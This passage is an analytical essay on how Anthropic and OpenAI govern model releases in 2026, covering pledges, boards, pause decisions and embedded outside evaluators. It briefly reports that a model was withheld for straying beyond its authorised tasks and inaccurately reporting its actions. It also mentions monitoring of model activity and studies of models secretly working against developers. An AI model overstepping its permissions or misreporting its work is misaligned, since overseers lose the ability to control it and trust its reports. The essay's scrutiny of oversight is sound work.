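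None of these teams could block a release. Neither can the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff that judges how risky a model is and whether its safeguards are adequate. It makes "recommendations to leadership" (OpenAI, 2025). Dissolving a team can still do a lot of harm, because the board committee relies on evidence that such teams produce.

### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain the AI industry's best-known promise to stop. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had promised to pause if its models reached one of the policy's capability levels before the matching safeguards were ready. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

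Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". A board member preferred a more flexible response over binding the company in advance.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gave outsiders more information by introducing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out the company's safety plans, and Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. It also contains rules for choosing outside reviewers of those reports and giving them access. Anthropic (2026) fairly described the changes as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, but a reviewer who finds a Risk Report unconvincing cannot block the model's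 release.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some concluded such commitments from AI companies are worthless. Anthropic's defenders can point out that the original wording of the pledge was less firm than its reputation. In the passage PC Gamer quotes, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause". But some Anthropic staff had encouraged people to treat the pledge as binding.

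Anthropic's argument about competitors is partly convincing. If it had stopped alone, companies with weaker safeguards might have built the same systems a few months later, and Anthropic would have had less money and influence to improve safety. But almost any developer can make this argument at almost any time. A promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company, and a company under pressure will find it easy to conclude that its lead is too small to stop, especially since Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead.

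The company can also change the policy often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Frequent updates may be sensible, though, when models are changing quickly.

### Could Anthropic's trust stop a model?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main check on the company's management and investors. Anthropic set it up in 2023 with trustees who have no financial stake in the company. Their special class of shares lets them choose some of Anthropic's directors, and the company designed the arrangement so that this number would rise in stages to a majority.

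The trustees cannot order Anthropic to hold back a model. They would have to choose directors willing to overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and those directors would then have to act. That could influence the company's direction over several years, but it is poorly suited to stopping a release planned for next week. OpenAI's committee has much more direct power over releases.

Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a sufficiently large majority agrees. No attorney general has an agreement with Anthropic like California's with OpenAI. Under version 2.2 of the safety policy, the chief executive and another senior official proposed changes and the board approved them, while the trust had only a consultative role.

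### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI weakened its written commitments less visibly than Anthropic, by publishing a second document. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, remains in effect. In May 2026 the company added a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain compares the two:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
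|---|---|---|
| Models with "critical" capabilities | Stop further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testers | Work with them on evaluations and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges risks and safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Does not give the group this responsibility |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely left out |

Not For Private Gain expects SB 53's penalties for breaking a safety framework to apply to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI has kept its most demanding promises in a separate document, which would therefore be harder to enforce. This suggests that making safety frameworks enforceable can lead companies to promise less in them.

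OpenAI's stricter framework also left management a lot of discretion. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic adopted a similar idea ten months later. OpenAI's framework also did not specify the safeguards for a model with critical capabilities, because the company intended to add them before building such a model.

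OpenAI had a model with critical hacking abilities before it had finished updating its safety framework. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had these abilities and would need stronger safeguards, and the company began releasing the model that week. The safeguards may have been good, but OpenAI chose them when it already had the model, which is when a company has the most reason to be lenient.

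### Who decided on the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI nevertheless stopped work several times in 2026. In August it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it stopped training its top models on tasks that used external tools. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

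OpenAI said that its stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored activity. The pauses weaken the claim that no company can slow down alone, although a pause of a few weeks is much easier to sustain than one that lasts until researchers solve a difficult problem.

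The public evidence suggests that management made the decisions. Altman announced the August pause, writing "We have paused some frontier RL training", and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also describes the pause as the company's own choice. Jain explained that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations and fell short in keeping to its authorised tasks and accurately reporting what it had done, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Neither account mentions an order from the board's committee.

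The committee may still have played a part in private. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, describes it as having the final say on releases. Managers who expect a refusal have good reason to withdraw a model first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the company's safety decisions "may be reviewed" with its advisory group and overseen by the committee, which doesn't establish that the committee considered this model.

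Who ordered a pause matters most when work restarts. Management can lift its own pause as soon as it is satisfied or competition becomes too intense. By 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company would resume frontier training with stronger defences. If the committee had ordered the pause, management would have needed to persuade the committee to lift it.

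Staff below board level can now stop some model activity. OpenAI's monitoring system alerts staff to suspicious activity by its models. If an alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. A rule like this might have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and it works much faster than a board committee. These staff still report to Altman, so the rule depends on his continued support.

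### What the embedded evaluators can do

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the kind of access employees have. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These promises go further than the White House accord, which doesn't guarantee outside auditors any particular level of access.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said that in negotiations as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that trade secrets would reach competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied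 seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic announced a fairly strong agreement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI then announced narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models, data, documents and staff chosen for each project |
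| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Short pilots with agreed subjects and no access to the company's internal chat |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | Varies by agreement, with redactions of confidential information |
| Power to block a release | None announced | None announced |

The agreement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information, which makes it harder for Anthropic to hide an embarrassing finding by calling it confidential. Other evaluators get weaker terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological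 and chemical chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, was in that tier.

OpenAI's agreements look weaker than Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce has only six weeks and can't publish results about models used solely inside the company. METR's first project covers a single training run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

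Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed objected that these terms make it easy for the company to conceal what it wants to. They had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it had fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believe it was for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without seeing the evidence. Whatever their reason, the dismissals may make staff less willing to tell an evaluator about a problem, and contractual access to documents doesn't make up for that.

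Both companies also choose their evaluators, who may worry that a harsh report will lose them the next contract. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes this relationship as lopsided. In the same article, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. So even an evaluator with full access and editorial freedom could approve a dangerous model by mistake.

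Even if an evaluator's warning is correct, the company still decides whether to release the model. METR could publish a finding that a Claude model was unsafe, and Anthropic could lawfully release it the same day. The publicity might deter Anthropic, especially if customers or officials paid attention. At OpenAI, an evaluator's warning could also reach the Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to act on it, but the published terms don't appear to guarantee that evaluators can report directly to the committee. If Apollo's assessment began when OpenAI signed the agreement, it would end around March 2027, so its reports will be an early test of whether a critical finding changes a release.
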